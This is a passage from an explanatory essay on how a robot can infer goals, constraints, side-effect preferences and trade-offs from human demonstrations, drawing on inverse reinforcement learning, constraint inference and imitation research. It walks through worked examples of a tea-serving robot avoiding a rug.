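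However, her path is just as certain under "take exactly these eight steps". The robot again needs a prior in favour of simpler explanations.

Specifications are also easier to combine than rewards. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of "avoid obstacles *and* reach the goal", where both parts must hold. If a designer adds two rewards together instead, the robot may give up one part to get more reward from the other. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues found that learning specifications can help avoid such problems.

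The main difficulty is the amount of computation. A direct calculation considers every possible path, and with four moves per step, there are 268 million paths of 14 steps. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) reduces the running time from exponential in the length of the episode to polynomial by using binary decision diagrams, which store identical parts of a decision tree only once. For example, if the task is "visit A and come back", paths that reach the same square at the same step can share a continuation if all of them have visited A or none of them have.

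The set of possible specifications is often infinite, so the robot also needs an efficient way to search it. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) turns this search into a series of simpler problems, such as finding a small *automaton* consistent with a set of example sequences. An automaton is a simple machine that tracks progress. For the round trip, it needs only three states: "not yet at A", "on the way back" and "done".

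A robot could use such an automaton to choose its next goal, first A and then the starting square, and pursue each with the policy it already has. It would still need to look ahead, as in the example of the thrown object. It could instead add the automaton's state to its own and learn a new policy for reaching "done", but it would then have to train again after the demonstration.

### Was the order required?

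Whichever method it uses, a robot can rarely tell from one trajectory whether the person had to do the steps in that order. Suppose she starts at (0,0), visits A and then B at (2,3). This takes 4 + 5 = 9 steps, while visiting B first would take 5 + 5 = 10. Even if the order didn't matter to her, she would probably visit A first. With a reward of −1 per step, the maximum-entropy model gives that choice a probability of 0.73.

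If the order is required, she visits A first with certainty. With equal priors, the probability that the order is required is then

1 / (1 + 0.73) = 0.58

The demonstration has only raised it from 0.50 to 0.58. Five identical demonstrations would raise it to 0.83.

A demonstration from a different starting point would be much more useful. If she starts at (2,2), next to B, visiting A first takes 9 steps and visiting B first takes 6. Someone who didn't care about the order would visit A first only about 5% of the time. If she goes to A first, this one trajectory raises the probability that she cares about the order from 0.50 to 0.95, about as much as ten repetitions of the original demonstration. People in Baker and colleagues' third experiment also used this kind of evidence to infer subgoals.

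The number of possible rules grows with the number of steps. If the demonstrator takes three steps in a row, there are seven possibilities for which steps had to come before which, from no required order to a completely fixed one. With five steps, there are 357.

If the robot cannot ask, it can weigh the extra steps needed to keep the demonstrated order against the risk of wrongly changing it. Suppose it has seen only the original demonstration and now starts at (2,2). Keeping the order takes 3 extra steps, while changing it has a 58% chance of being a mistake. The robot should therefore visit A first if a mistake would be worse than about 5 extra steps (3 ÷ 0.58).

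## When the demonstrator is respecting a constraint

The excess-cost check flagged the 8-step detour to A in the grid example but does not show why the person took it. She started at (0,0), went down to (0,−2), across to (4,−2) and up to A at (4,0), although a straight walk would have taken 4 steps. If a rug covers the squares (2,−1), (2,0) and (2,1), and she never walks on it, she is respecting a *constraint*, a limit she keeps to even when breaking it would get her to the goal sooner.

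### A rug on the direct route

The shortest path around the rug takes 8 steps: two up or down, four across and two back to her starting row. Excess cost compares her path with the lowest-cost one, so it depends on whether she is allowed to cross the rug.

| | Cheapest path to A | Excess cost for A | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rug allowed | 4 | 8 − 4 = 4 | exp(−4) = 0.018 |
| Rug off limits | 8 | 8 − 8 = 0 | exp(0) = 1 |

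The detour favours the constraint by exp(4), or about 55:1. If the robot starts with a 1% probability that the rug is off limits, the odds rise from 1:99 to about 55:99, a probability of 36%. B's excess cost is 8 in both cases, so A remains by far the more likely goal.

A probability of 36% can be enough to act on. Going around the rug takes 4 extra steps, so the robot should go around if a stain would be worse than about 11 extra steps (4 ÷ 0.36). A robot given only the goal "reach A" has no reason to make this comparison, so it walks straight across (2,0).

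Suppose she had instead walked from (0,0) to a chair at (−4,0). This takes 4 steps whether or not the rug is off limits, so the ratio is exp(0) = 1 and the probability stays at 1%, even after a hundred such walks. The robot can learn whether the rug is off limits only from trips where crossing it would have shortened the route.

### Other explanations of the detour

Many other constraints fit the same path. Forbidding three squares is enough to make 8 steps the shortest route, and 21 sets of three do this while leaving her own path free. One of these sets is the rug's three squares moved one column to the left. The robot can prefer the rug's actual position only because it sees a rug there and knows that people sometimes avoid rugs.

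A stop along the way would also explain the path. If she wanted to look out of a window at (2,−2), the shortest route to A through that square takes 8 steps.

The limit could also be her own. If she was pushing a trolley that catches on rugs, a robot carrying a cup could safely walk across. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) studies demonstrators with such limits, such as a person whose joystick moves a robot arm only in a flat plane. The method learns a reward for progress from the demonstrations, then lets the robot look for a faster way. A real arm finished its task in 12 seconds, ten times faster than with behaviour cloning. This search makes sense when the joystick caused the detour, but it would take the tea robot across the rug even if it should stay off.

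### Inferring constraints from the paths people avoid

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry, turns this kind of reasoning into an algorithm. The robot is given the person's reward, such as −1 per step until she reaches A, and looks for the constraints that make her paths most probable.

1. Use the maximum-entropy model to predict how she would move without constraints.
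2. For each candidate constraint, calculate the share of predicted paths that would break it at least once. A candidate can forbid a square, an action or a feature such as "on a rug".
3. Discard every candidate that a demonstration breaks.
4. Add the remaining candidate with the largest share.
5. Predict her paths again and repeat, until another constraint would bring the predictions hardly any closer to the demonstrations.

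The share matters because forbidding some paths makes the others more probable. If a constraint rules out a share p of the predicted paths, each demonstration that respects it becomes 1/(1 − p) times as probable. In the rug example, the ratio of 55 means a share of about 98%. If hardly any predicted paths cross the rug, p is close to 0 and the demonstration gives almost no evidence about whether the rug is forbidden.

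If she makes the same detour twice, the ratio is 55², or about 3,000, and the probability of the constraint rises to 97% if the only alternative is chance. But a second identical detour does not help the robot choose between the rug, the window and the trolley.

The designer has to limit the candidate constraints. If any set of squares were allowed, the best explanation would be that every square she didn't walk on is off limits. Adding one small constraint at a time and stopping early avoids this. The constraints chosen this way always rule out at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size. A "rug" feature also helps, because it rules out all the 4-step and 6-step paths at once, which no single square can do.

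Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. The constraints it found were correct, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would almost never make that move even if it were allowed. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a lenient stopping rule, the algorithm matched the observed paths closely but inferred many constraints that did not exist.

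The algorithm was also tested on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. It found the obstacle, but missed some of its squares and wrongly marked three others. It had learned the walkers' reward from earlier recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. A household robot could do something similar if it had watched people cross the room before the rug was there.

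A single lapse can cause this algorithm to miss a constraint. If the person steps on the rug once while carrying a heavy box, step 3 discards "no rugs", even if she avoids the rug on all other days.

### How many demonstrations a constraint needs

Researchers call this field *inverse constrained reinforcement learning*. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that its methods usually assume a known reward because many combinations of rewards and constraints explain the same behaviour. A robot that also has to infer the goal from the same trajectory has a harder problem, because it can't recognise a detour without knowing where the person was going.

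One demonstration can be enough to infer a constraint if the designer already knows almost everything about it. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) gave their method the form of each constraint with one number missing, such as the size of an obstacle whose centre was given. From one trajectory, the method recovered the missing number exactly for a simulated quadcopter and came close for two other robots. For a four-legged robot, it put a boundary at −2.05 instead of −3.

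When the constraint's form is unknown, their method learns to predict the effects of actions, makes small changes to what the expert did, and keeps the variations that would have earned more reward. If the expert did as well as the constraint allowed, each of these variations must break the constraint. In the grid, walking straight to A would have saved 4 steps, so something on that route must be off limits. If the expert had taken the detour out of carelessness, the method would infer a constraint that doesn't exist, because it assumes that the expert never wastes effort.

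This version needs far more data. On five simulated walking and running robots, it used 50 trajectories, or about 50,000 steps, per robot, and the resulting policies still broke the constraint in roughly 3 to 74 of every 1,000 steps. In four mazes, its maps of the forbidden areas overlapped the true ones by an average of 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. The main earlier method scored 0.43, even though it also had examples of behaviour that could break the constraint.

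A list of candidates makes the problem much easier. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated pairs of robots carrying an object together. One robot had a hidden limitation, such as a joint that could not turn fast enough, and an observer had to identify it from the movements of both robots. The table shows the observer's error, where 0 means a perfect description.

| Task | Candidates | 1 demonstration | 2 | 4 | 8 |
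|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a rod in two dimensions | 2,665 | 0.058 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Carrying a beam with two fixed arms | 172 | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Carrying a beam with two mobile arms | 475 | 0.190 | 0.130 | 0.069 | 0.009 |

The observer knew the goal of each demonstration and had an accurate model of how the robots chose their actions. A household robot watching a person would have neither, so it would probably do worse than these numbers in the rug example.

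If the robot can't get enough demonstrations, it can at least act cautiously. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets the user choose a confidence level, such as 80%, and looks for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. In tests with 100, 200 and 300 trajectories, the agent earned more reward with more trajectories because it could safely relax the constraint. If the reward is still too low, the user knows to collect more demonstrations.

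Well-chosen demonstrations can also partly make up for having few of them. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025), the learner chooses the start and goal of the next demonstration based on what it doesn't yet know about the constraint. This gave more accurate estimates of the constraint than choosing them at random. The tea robot could ask to see a trip between two points on opposite sides of the rug.

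### When a penalty can replace a constraint

A penalty in the reward function would explain the detour equally well. Suppose each step on the rug costs an extra k. The direct route has one such step, so it costs 4 + k. If k is above 4, the detour is the better route and its excess cost is 0, just as it is under the constraint.

If someone puts down a longer rug, from (2,−3) to (2,3), the way around takes 12 steps. A robot that has learned a penalty of 5 will now cross the rug, because 4 steps plus the penalty total 9, but a robot that has learned the constraint will still go around.

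A change in the reward can have the same effect. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a short route through a forbidden state earns 10 and a longer route that avoids it earns 9. A penalty of 1.5 reduces the short route's value to 8.5, so the agent takes the longer one. But if the longer route earns only 8 in a new environment, the agent goes through the forbidden state despite the penalty.

A huge penalty, such as 1,000 points, behaves like a constraint in any small room where the robot moves reliably and some route avoids the rug. If every route crosses the rug, the constraint keeps the robot from crossing, but a robot with only the penalty would cross, because it loses a point per step and would eventually lose more than 1,000 by waiting.

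Some limits allow a certain amount of a bad thing, and then there may be no penalty that works. Suppose a person accepts one step on a wide rug but no more, and the robot has three routes:

| Route | Steps | Steps on the rug | Cost with penalty k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 10 | 3 | 10 + 3k |
| Over one corner | 16 | 1 | 16 + k |
| All the way around | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The corner route is the shortest one she accepts. But it scores higher than the straight route only if the penalty k is above 3, and higher than the long way around only if k is below 2. No value of k satisfies both conditions, so the robot either takes too many steps on the rug or makes an unnecessary detour.

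Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that no fixed penalty gives the right answer in a simple one-variable problem, and argue that the same can happen in neural network training. They also show that a penalty can reproduce the constrained solution if the problem is convex and the penalty is exactly the right size. Convex roughly means that mixing two acceptable solutions never gives a worse result than the average of the two. Finding the right size can be slow. In an example they repeat from earlier work, it took seven full training runs to make half of a network's parameters zero.

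*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) shows how sensitive the result can be to the size of the penalty. In one of its tasks, with a simulated four-legged robot, policies trained with a penalty of 1 largely ignored the constraint, while those trained with a penalty of 5 never learned to earn any reward.

Ramirez and colleagues also object that someone can relax a requirement unnoticed when it is written as a penalty, because lowering a number looks like ordinary tuning. They accept that penalties suit softer preferences, and that a system that meets a constraint in training may still break it on new data. For the tea robot, the choice between a penalty and a constraint depends on whether the person would tell it to just walk across if the detour were long enough. If she would, she has a penalty in mind.

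### Side effects and the state of the room

People rarely mention everything they want a robot to leave alone. Someone who asks for tea does not add that the robot shouldn't break the vase by the door. A single goal state does not prevent a side effect such as a broken vase unless it also specifies that the vase is intact.

The state of the room can provide some of the missing information. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people have usually lived in a room before a robot arrives. If a vase is still standing in a busy passage, they have probably been careful with it.

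Their algorithm assumes that a person, Alice, acted in the room for a certain number of steps according to the maximum-entropy model. It searches for the reward that makes the present state most probable, taking into account every past that could have led to it. The robot then adds this reward to the one in its instructions. The researchers compared this method with following the instructions alone, penalising any change to the room, and penalising actions that make other states unreachable.

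| Situation | Desired behaviour | Instructions only | Penalise change | Penalise lost states | Infer from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vase stands on the robot's route | Walk around it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A toy train crosses the route | Leave it running | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A basket near some trees holds two apples | Pick more apples | No | No | No | Yes |
| The train needs a battery, but the instructions don't mention it | Use a spare battery | No | No | No | Yes |
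| A vase stands far from Alice's route but on the robot's | Walk around it | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The robot that penalised change immediately broke the train to stop it from moving. In the battery example, avoiding all side effects would also be wrong, since Alice wanted someone to use the battery.

The last row shows the same problem as the walk to the chair. Alice would never have gone near that vase, so we can't infer from its being intact whether she cared about it. When the robot did not know where she had started, it also considered routes that passed the vase, and then it avoided breaking the vase.

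All of these rooms were small grids, and the algorithm had an exact model of how they worked and a list of the features that might matter. The inference also depends on how long the robot assumes Alice has been there. If she had 100 steps and collected only two apples, she can't have wanted apples very much.

For the tea robot, this evidence could supplement the single trajectory. A spotless white rug between the kitchen and the table would suggest that people walk around it, while a worn path across it would suggest that they walk over it. If the spotless rug raises the prior probability of the constraint from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, the 8-step detour then raises it to 86% instead of 36%.

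The robot still has to separate what Alice was doing from what she was careful about. Shah and colleagues suggest looking for preferences that stay the same while people's tasks vary. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) similarly infer shared constraints and individual preferences from demonstrations by experts with different objectives. Their method did better than earlier ones on a standard grid world, but it needs trajectories from several people.

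### When the manner is part of the task

In some tasks, the demonstrator wants to teach an inefficient action. Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) tested whether 14-month-old infants can recognize these cases. An adult switched on a light by touching it with her forehead. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* reports that infants copied the head touch if her hands had been free, but used their own hands if she had been holding a blanket around herself.

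This became known as *rational imitation*. The blanket explains why the adult used her head, so an infant with free hands can ignore that part. Without the blanket, nothing else explains the head touch, so it may be part of the task. The tea robot could likewise infer that the demonstrator took the detour because of the trolley, and that it has no reason to copy the detour itself.

Later evidence casts doubt on whether infants reason like this. *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* (Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues, 2012) changed how noticeable the surroundings were and found the opposite pattern. It argues that infants copy less when distracted. In *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, 10 of 20 infants copied the head touch when the adult's hands were covered, compared with 4 of 10 when they were visible. That difference was not significant,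 but an experiment with only 30 infants could easily have missed a real one.

In *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) found alternative explanations for the results behind another rejection of rational imitation. The principle may still suit robots even if infants do not use it.

There is much stronger evidence that older children and adults copy actions with no apparent purpose, which psychologists call *overimitation*. Horner and Whiten first observed it in three- and four-year-olds who had to get a reward out of a puzzle box, which was transparent, so they could see that some of the demonstrated actions did nothing. *Social Learning in the Real-World* tested people who did not know they were in an experiment, and found that 84 of 100 who had watched a demonstration copied at least some of its irrelevant actions. Only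 18 of 121 performed such actions without a demonstration. Adults copied irrelevant actions about as often as children did.

*The direct perception hypothesis* mentions a three-year-old who twisted a useless pin 161 times. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans behave more like a robot that infers goals. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that they skip the actions they recognise as irrelevant and go straight for the reward.

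Overimitation helps children learn customs. Bowing to a guest or clinking glasses before a drink has no visible effect on the final state, so a child who copied only useful actions would never learn either. Social cues also seem to matter. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014) found that older children among their 94 participants copied more unnecessary actions from a live demonstrator than from a video.

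These experiments measure what observers copy, so they do not show how often the manner of doing something matters to demonstrators. They do show that people often copy the manner when they don't know its purpose. A robot serving tea at a formal ceremony would need to do this too, but in the kitchen it would do better without the pin.

### Imposing known constraints separately

A defender of goal inference can reply that the constraints can be specified separately from the goal. The designer can give the robot a list of rules, such as "stay off rugs" and "never carry hot drinks over a person", and the robot can look for the best way to reach the goal while obeying them. With the first rule, a robot that has inferred only A will plan an 8-step route.

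An observer can learn a constraint from demonstrations and apply it while pursuing a new goal that comes from elsewhere. After eight demonstrations, the observer in Ye and colleagues' experiments took over from one of the two robots and had to carry the object around obstacles it had not seen before. With the rod, it succeeded in 92.6% of trials when its planner applied the limitation it had inferred, and in 51.9% when the planner did not. With two fixed arms, the rates were 85.2% and 0%.

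The robot should also use its rules while inferring the goal. Suppose the person has only walked down to (0,−2) so far, and could be heading for A or a cupboard at (2,−4). A robot that ignores the rug gives the cupboard a probability of 0.98, because going down first is an inefficient way to reach A. If it includes the rule that she avoids rugs, it gives each goal a probability of 0.50, because both have an excess cost of 0.

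Acting on the rules is harder if the robot trained its policy before anyone wrote them. Its policy for reaching A goes straight across (2,0). A simple filter that blocks forbidden steps would leave the robot at (1,0), still trying to move right. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) learns a filter that steers the robot away from states where it could no longer avoid breaking the rule. But such a filter may not find a way around (2,0). The designer could train the policy with the list of forbidden squares as an extra input, or use a planner to give it intermediate goals such as (0,−2) and (4,−2).

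Separate rules work only for constraints that someone has thought of and can describe. "Stay under 40 decibels" is easy to check, but "serve the tea respectfully" is not. Rules also need exceptions, since a person who keeps people off the white rug may not mind the robot crossing the doormat. And because a strict rule always takes priority over the goal, the robot will not deliver the tea if every route to the table crosses a rug, even if the person would gladly have accepted one step on the corner.

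## When the choice depends on preferences and trade-offs

Sometimes a demonstration ends in a state that was not the demonstrator's first choice. Suppose a student leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican trucks visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots for them, one in plain view and one behind a building. Today the Korean truck is in the visible spot. The student walks past it, looks behind the building, finds the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

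Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, showed animations like this to 16 people. The viewers inferred that the student's goal was the Mexican truck, which was not in the scene. They judged that he liked Mexican food best, Korean second and Lebanese least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building.

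The last-state rule infers the goal "at the Korean truck". A robot that uses this goal to fetch the student's lunch will do well as long as the Mexican truck is absent, but when that truck comes, the robot will buy his second choice. The excess-cost check would flag the demonstration, because he walked much further than he needed to for Korean food. But neither of the trucks on campus that day would explain the walk.

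### Why the inference needs beliefs as well as desires

The student could not see behind the building when he set off, so his walk depended on what he thought was there as well as on what he wanted. Suppose that looking costs him 6 extra steps whatever he finds, and that we measure the value of each meal in steps. Looking is then worthwhile if

P(Mexican truck is there) × (value of Mexican − value of Korean) > 6

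If he was 90% sure of finding the Mexican truck, Mexican food only has to be worth about 7 steps more to him than Korean to explain his walk. If he thought the chance was 10%, the difference has to be more than 60 steps. So we can't tell from the walk how strongly he prefers Mexican food without knowing how likely he thought he was to find the truck.

The model in the food-truck study therefore infers beliefs and desires together. It assumes the student notices everything in his line of sight, updates his beliefs with Bayes' rule, and plans his route with a small penalty for each step and some randomness. It then calculates the probability of the observed walk under each combination of initial beliefs and desires. The viewers rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios, and the table shows how well four models' predictions correlated with these ratings.

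| Model | What it assumes | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | The student finds out where the trucks are by looking | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| No uncertainty | He knows where every truck is from the start | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Free movement | Walking costs him nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Motion cues | Moving towards a spot indicates desire and belief, with weights fitted to people's ratings | 0.62 | 0.77 |

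The student's walk behind the building would have been a mistake if he had known the Lebanese truck was there, so a model that leaves out his uncertainty can infer little from it. If walking took no effort, he could look behind the building out of idle curiosity. The motion cues matched the belief ratings about as well as the full model did, but they were the worst predictor of desires.

The 73 scenarios behind the correlation of 0.91 fall into only seven types of story. People's ratings of desire hardly varied within a type, and the model did not predict the small variation there was.

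A second experiment reversed the problem by telling 176 people how an agent ranked three food carts and asking them to work out from its path where the carts stood. The full model's correlation with their answers was again 0.91, compared with 0.46 to 0.63 for the simpler models. A robot could use the same reasoning to learn about parts of a room that its camera does not cover. As in the earlier maze experiments, these scores measure agreement with observers, not accuracy about a real student.

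### What a goal state omits

Suppose the robot correctly infers that the student wants Mexican food and stores "at the Mexican truck" as the goal. On a day when that truck is absent, the goal reward is 0 whatever the robot does, so the robot has no reason to prefer Korean food to Lebanese, or either to coming back with nothing.

A ranked list of goals, such as "Mexican, then Korean, then Lebanese", would solve this problem because the robot could move down the list when a truck is missing. But the list does not specify how far the robot should walk on the chance of finding the Mexican truck. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, explain that a ranking of outcomes cannot settle choices between gambles, because it does not show how much better one outcome is than another.

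To measure this, we can give Mexican food a value of 1 and Lebanese food a value of 0. The value of Korean food is the probability p at which the student would be indifferent between Korean food for certain and a gamble that gives him Mexican food with probability p and Lebanese food otherwise. He ranks the three foods in the same order whether p is 0.8 or 0.3, but he should choose the Korean truck over an even gamble between Mexican and Lebanese food if p is 0.8, and take the gamble if p is 0.3.

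Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also consider people who care only about the state they end up in. Describing these preferences fully still takes a number φ(s) for every state, and the value of a trajectory from s to s′ is φ(s′) − φ(s). A single goal is the special case in which φ is 1 in one state and 0 everywhere else. In the room of 100 squares, the general case has 98 unknown numbers, since the scale and the zero point are arbitrary. Even these 98 numbers would leave out the student's dislike of extra steps, because someone with such preferences would not mind a long walk.

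### How much one choice reveals

The person with the tea may also have to weigh delay against risk. Suppose one of her two routes is 2 minutes faster but has a 1% chance of a spill. If she knows this and takes the slower route, a spill must be at least as bad for her as 2 ÷ 0.01 = 200 minutes of delay. If she takes the faster route, a spill is at most as bad as 200 minutes of delay.

Either way, her choice only bounds the exchange rate between spills and minutes. If she took the slower route, the robot can also infer that it should not take a 1% risk of a spill to save 1 minute, because that risk makes sense only if a spill is no worse than losing 100 minutes. But it can't infer whether to take the same risk to save 5 minutes, where the break-even point is 500. If it later sees her take that risk, it can conclude that her rate is between 200 and 500 minutes per spill.

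Even the bound is less firm if people act with some randomness. In the maximum-entropy model with a reward of −1 per minute, someone who considers a spill as bad as 300 minutes takes the slower route 73% of the time, while someone who considers it as bad as 100 minutes does so 27% of the time. Seeing the slower route once therefore favours the higher figure by only 2.7 to 1. The bound also depends on what she believes. If she thought the risk was 5%, choosing the slower route would show only that she considers a spill at least as bad as 40 minutes.

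A robot with the goal "tea on the table" makes the same kind of trade-off, but the discount factor determines how much risk it accepts to save time. If each step takes 10 seconds and γ = 0.99, a delay of 2 minutes multiplies the value of arriving by 0.99¹², or about 0.89. So the robot will accept up to an 11% chance of never delivering the tea to arrive 2 minutes sooner. The designer probably chose γ to make training work, without considering how it would affect the risk of spills.

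### When recovering a reward would help

Recovering a reward function would work better here if the robot could watch enough varied choices. A reward of −1 per minute and −c per spill has one unknown, c, and each new choice between speed and safety narrows its range. Once the robot has a good estimate of c, it can choose between routes that the person never took. Similarly, the robot could use a value for each truck and a penalty per step to decide when to go and look behind the building.

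These trade-offs are linear, meaning the weight on each minute and the weight on each spill never change. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that many other trade-offs cannot be expressed as an ordinary reward function, or *scalar Markov reward*.

Whether a reward can express a task depends on what "express" means. If the reward only has to make the desired policy the best one, the problem is trivial for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, because the designer can give 1 for each action the policy would take and −1 for any other. But a robot in a complicated environment rarely finds the best policy, so Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies in the right order. Under the 1 and −1 reward, a robot that hesitates in the hall but delivers the tea could score lower than one that follows the route exactly until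 it drops the cup at the end.

*Multi-objective* aims combine several rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that a scalar Markov reward can express such an aim only if the aim amounts to maximising a weighted sum of the separate rewards. This is because a policy's expected total reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state.

Suppose a robot has two cups of tea for two guests, and the host wants the guest who gets less tea to get as much as possible. The robot can give both cups to Ann, both to Ben, or one to each. If we ignore discounting, a weighted sum of the guests' cups values one cup each at the average of the other two options, so it can't rank the fair option above both of them. Adding a record of who already has tea to the state would solve this small example, but the theorem holds however many records the state contains. It also rules out nearly all goals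 of the form "avoid spills first, and use speed only to break ties" or "be as fast as possible while keeping spills below a limit".

*Risk-sensitive* aims depend on how much the total reward varies as well as on its average. Suppose one policy reliably earns 5, while another earns 11 half of the time and 0 otherwise. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but a cautious person may prefer the reliable 5. Economists usually model caution with a utility function that rises more slowly as the total grows. Skalse and Abate show that no scalar Markov reward can reproduce this curve. If two rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order and γ is at least 0.5, the total under one is a rescaled and shifted version of the total under the other. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much reward the agent has already collected, but a Markov reward does not depend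 on that amount.

This restriction can disappear in an environment shaped like a tree, where each state has only one possible history. A single tea delivery may be close enough to this case, since the designer can give each final outcome a value that reflects the person's caution. But the designer must know the environment in detail, and the resulting reward may be wrong in a different environment.

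*Modal* aims concern what the agent could do, as well as what it does. Skalse and Abate give the example of requiring that an agent always be able to return to its starting state. They prove that in any one known environment, some ordinary reward ranks the policies correctly, but no single ordinary reward does so in every environment if the aim is truly modal. Suppose the person props open a door that would lock behind her. A robot that learns a reward for propped doors will waste time propping doors that don't lock, and it will still walk through a one-way gate.

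All these limits apply to goal rewards too, though they may matter less in practice than in theory. In a small room where the robot can find the best policy, the reward may only need to get that policy right. Skalse and Abate leave open how much an agent would lose by approximating one of these aims with an ordinary reward, and in many household tasks the loss could be small.

A set of rewards, with a limit on the total for each, can express some tasks that a single reward cannot. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) returns to one such task, choosing a different action in each of two states. He gives the agent a reward of 1 each time it takes the second action and requires the discounted total to be between 2 and 8. With γ = 0.9, an agent that never takes this action scores 0 and one that always takes it scores 10, so both fail. An agent that takes it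 in only one of the states passes. Miura proves that some set of rewards and limits can separate acceptable from unacceptable policies whenever the policies are deterministic and differ in behavior. However, his proof may need one reward for every unacceptable policy, which would be far too many to infer from a demonstration.

### Goals that depend on other people's goals

People also act to help or hinder each other. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) describes a simulated robot that can push around a piece of cheese, which is an agent with its own goal. On each turn, the robot earns a bonus of ρ times the cheese's reward. The robot helps the cheese reach its goal if ρ is positive, hinders it if ρ is negative, and is neutral if ρ is zero.

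If the robot helps the cheese into a corner, an observer could store "cheese in the corner" as the robot's goal. This works only when the cheese wants to be in the corner, because an imitator with the stored goal would push it there even if it wanted to be somewhere else. Similarly, the person in the kitchen may have put the tea on the table only because her guest was sitting there.

"The guest has what she wants" can be a goal state only if the state includes what the guest wants. The robot then has to infer the guest's goal as well as the demonstrator's. Suppose there are four places for the cup, and the robot knows that the guest wants it by the armchair. Someone who is helping the guest puts it there, while someone who has an unrelated favourite spot does so one time in four. If the robot initially considers the two explanations equally likely, seeing the cup placed by the armchair raises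 the probability of helping from 50% to 80%. If the robot doesn't know what the guest wants, it learns almost nothing from the same demonstration about whether the person was helping.

Hindering someone often means limiting what they are able to do. When a parent puts medicine on the top shelf, the aim is that a toddler should not be able to get it. "Medicine on the top shelf" works as a goal until somebody leaves a chair next to the shelf, because the toddler may then be able to reach the medicine even though it hasn't moved.

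### Goals written as programs

A richer goal language can express more of these aims. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, asked people to invent single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom full of toys. They translated 98 of these games into short programs that score a recording of someone's play. A program can include conditions that must hold at the end, at some point, or in a certain order. In one game, the player had to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk. The goal state "block on the desk" would leave out the throw and both restrictions.

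A program that reads the whole recording can also base its score on the worse-served of two guests, or make each further point worth less. But Davidson and colleagues see no obvious way to write an abstract goal, such as doing well in school, as a program, and subjective goals may need a different program for each listener.

The 98 games do not show how common such goals are in everyday life, because every game had to have a scoring system and the researchers left out six unclear games and two that were too complex. The games are more useful as evidence about which goals an observer should consider likely. The five most common building blocks made up almost half of all uses, while half of the 126 different blocks appeared only once. An observer could give programs made of common blocks a higher prior probability, but would still have to give unusual ones some probability.

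A follow-up study, *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025), tried to infer the programs from behaviour. Players launched a ball at bins, conveyor belts and other objects, and invented 394 goals. One goal included a trade-off, giving 10 points for landing in the top bin, 5 for passing over the conveyors without hitting a portal, and −5 for hitting it.

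For each candidate goal, the method calculated the score of all 36,000 combinations of power and angle, then smoothed the scores so that near misses also counted as evidence. It gave higher-scoring shots a higher probability and chose the goal under which the player's shots were most probable. With two to eight candidates, it did substantially better than chance but was, in the researchers' words, "far from perfect".

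The method had at least six demonstrations of each goal, a simulator for every possible shot, and a list of candidate goals that always included the right one. A robot with one trajectory and no list would have a much harder problem. Some of the errors may come from assuming that every shot was an attempt to score well, since players can miss or deliberately show a range of outcomes. A language that can express trade-offs can describe the right goal, but a single demonstration will rarely be enough to identify it.

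### Whether preferences are the right target

So far, the robot's task has been to find out what the person prefers and act on it. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems with a broad role in someone's life.

One of their reasons is that preferences can be incomplete. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy where she faces a severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. If she cannot rank the two, no reward function can represent her preferences.

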